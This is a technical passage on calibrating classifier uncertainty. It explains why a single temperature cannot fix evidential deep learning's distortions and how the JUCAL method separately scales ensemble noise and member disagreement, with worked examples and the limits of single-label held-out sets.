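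A single temperature can correct a network that is overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount everywhere, but it cannot correct EDL's error for every label distribution, because the loss compresses different distributions by different amounts. At the minimum of the log-form loss with a full penalty, when labels split 50/50 between two of ten classes, those two classes get a probability of 0.16 each. A temperature of 0.136 would raise them to 0.48, which is nearly right. The same temperature would turn the prediction for a 60/40 split into 93% and 5%, and would make the prediction for a 95/5 split almost certain.

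One can apply the temperature to an ensemble's average prediction, or to each member's prediction before averaging. The first method scales the average as it would a single network's prediction, without accounting for whether the members agreed.

### JUCAL: one constant for noise and one for disagreement

*JUCAL*, short for joint uncertainty calibration, adjusts these two sources of uncertainty separately. If fₘ is the list of class scores from member m and f̄ is the average over members, the adjusted scores are

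[ f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄) ] / c₁.

The method applies softmax to each member's adjusted scores and averages the results. The constant c₁ is a temperature shared by all members and mainly changes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, while c₂ scales the disagreement between members. A grid search finds the pair with the lowest log-loss on held-out data, using only the members' outputs.

Suppose an ensemble of two is underconfident on familiar images and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. The table gives its probability of cat for one image of each kind, in a two-class problem:

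| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 73% and 73% | 95% and 27% |
| Average | 73% | 61% |
| After temperature scaling of the average, T = 0.5 | 88% | 71% |
| After JUCAL, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 2 | 88% | 50% |

A single temperature makes both predictions more confident. Two constants make the prediction for the familiar image more confident and the prediction for the unfamiliar image less confident, because the ensemble members disagreed only on the unfamiliar image.

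*JUCAL* tests its method on ensembles of fine-tuned language models across six text classification tasks. At best, the method reduced log-loss by 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and reduced the size of prediction sets, which list enough classes to include the right one at a chosen rate, by 20%. In some cases, an ensemble of five models adjusted this way did better than a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50, with about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

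The method works only where the ensemble members disagree. On the scrambled CIFAR-10H images, the ensemble's variance was only about a tenth of its squared error. Increasing c₂ could enlarge that variance, but scaling fₘ − f̄ has no effect where all the members make the same mistake, because the difference is zero.

### What one label per input can correct

Temperature scaling and *JUCAL* both fit their constants by minimising log-loss on a held-out set, which usually has one label per input. If each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator, one label per input is enough to improve the average prediction. Single labels are noisy, but over many inputs the log-loss still tends to be lowest when the predicted probabilities match the annotators' frequencies.

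Calibrating on majority-vote labels moves the predictions away from the annotators' label frequencies. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on every held-out image and the network predicts exactly that split. The majority label is always the class the network rates more likely, so the log-loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and temperature scaling pushes a correct prediction of 60% toward 100%.

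Corrupted held-out labels cause the opposite error. For example, a network that is always right and scores the correct class 10 points above each of nine others has a confidence of 99.96%. If 40% of the held-out labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, the best temperature for those labels is 3.84, which lowers the confidence to 60%. ECE falls to zero on the noisy labels but rises to 0.40 on clean ones. A user who knows the noise rate can correct for it, but the calibration step alone cannot distinguish wrong labels from ambiguous images.

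Even with perfect labels, one label per input does not determine whether the variance is right. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict 55% and 45% heads for every coin in a group. Changing c₂ moves the two predictions symmetrically about 50%, so their average does not change. The log-loss on held-out single tosses therefore stays at 0.693 and cannot be used to choose c₂. If the coins are fair, the correct c₂ is 0, which removes the variance. If they are the biased coins from the earlier examples, it is about 11, which moves the predictions to 90% and 10%.

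In most real ensembles, c₂ does affect the average prediction, so minimising the log-loss selects the value that gives the best average prediction. The resulting variance can still be far from the squared error. Tuning SNGP's kernel amplitude or the scale of an epinet's random prior on single labels has the same limitation. Choosing these constants to match the actual error requires at least some held-out inputs with two independent labels, the same information that pair prediction uses in training.
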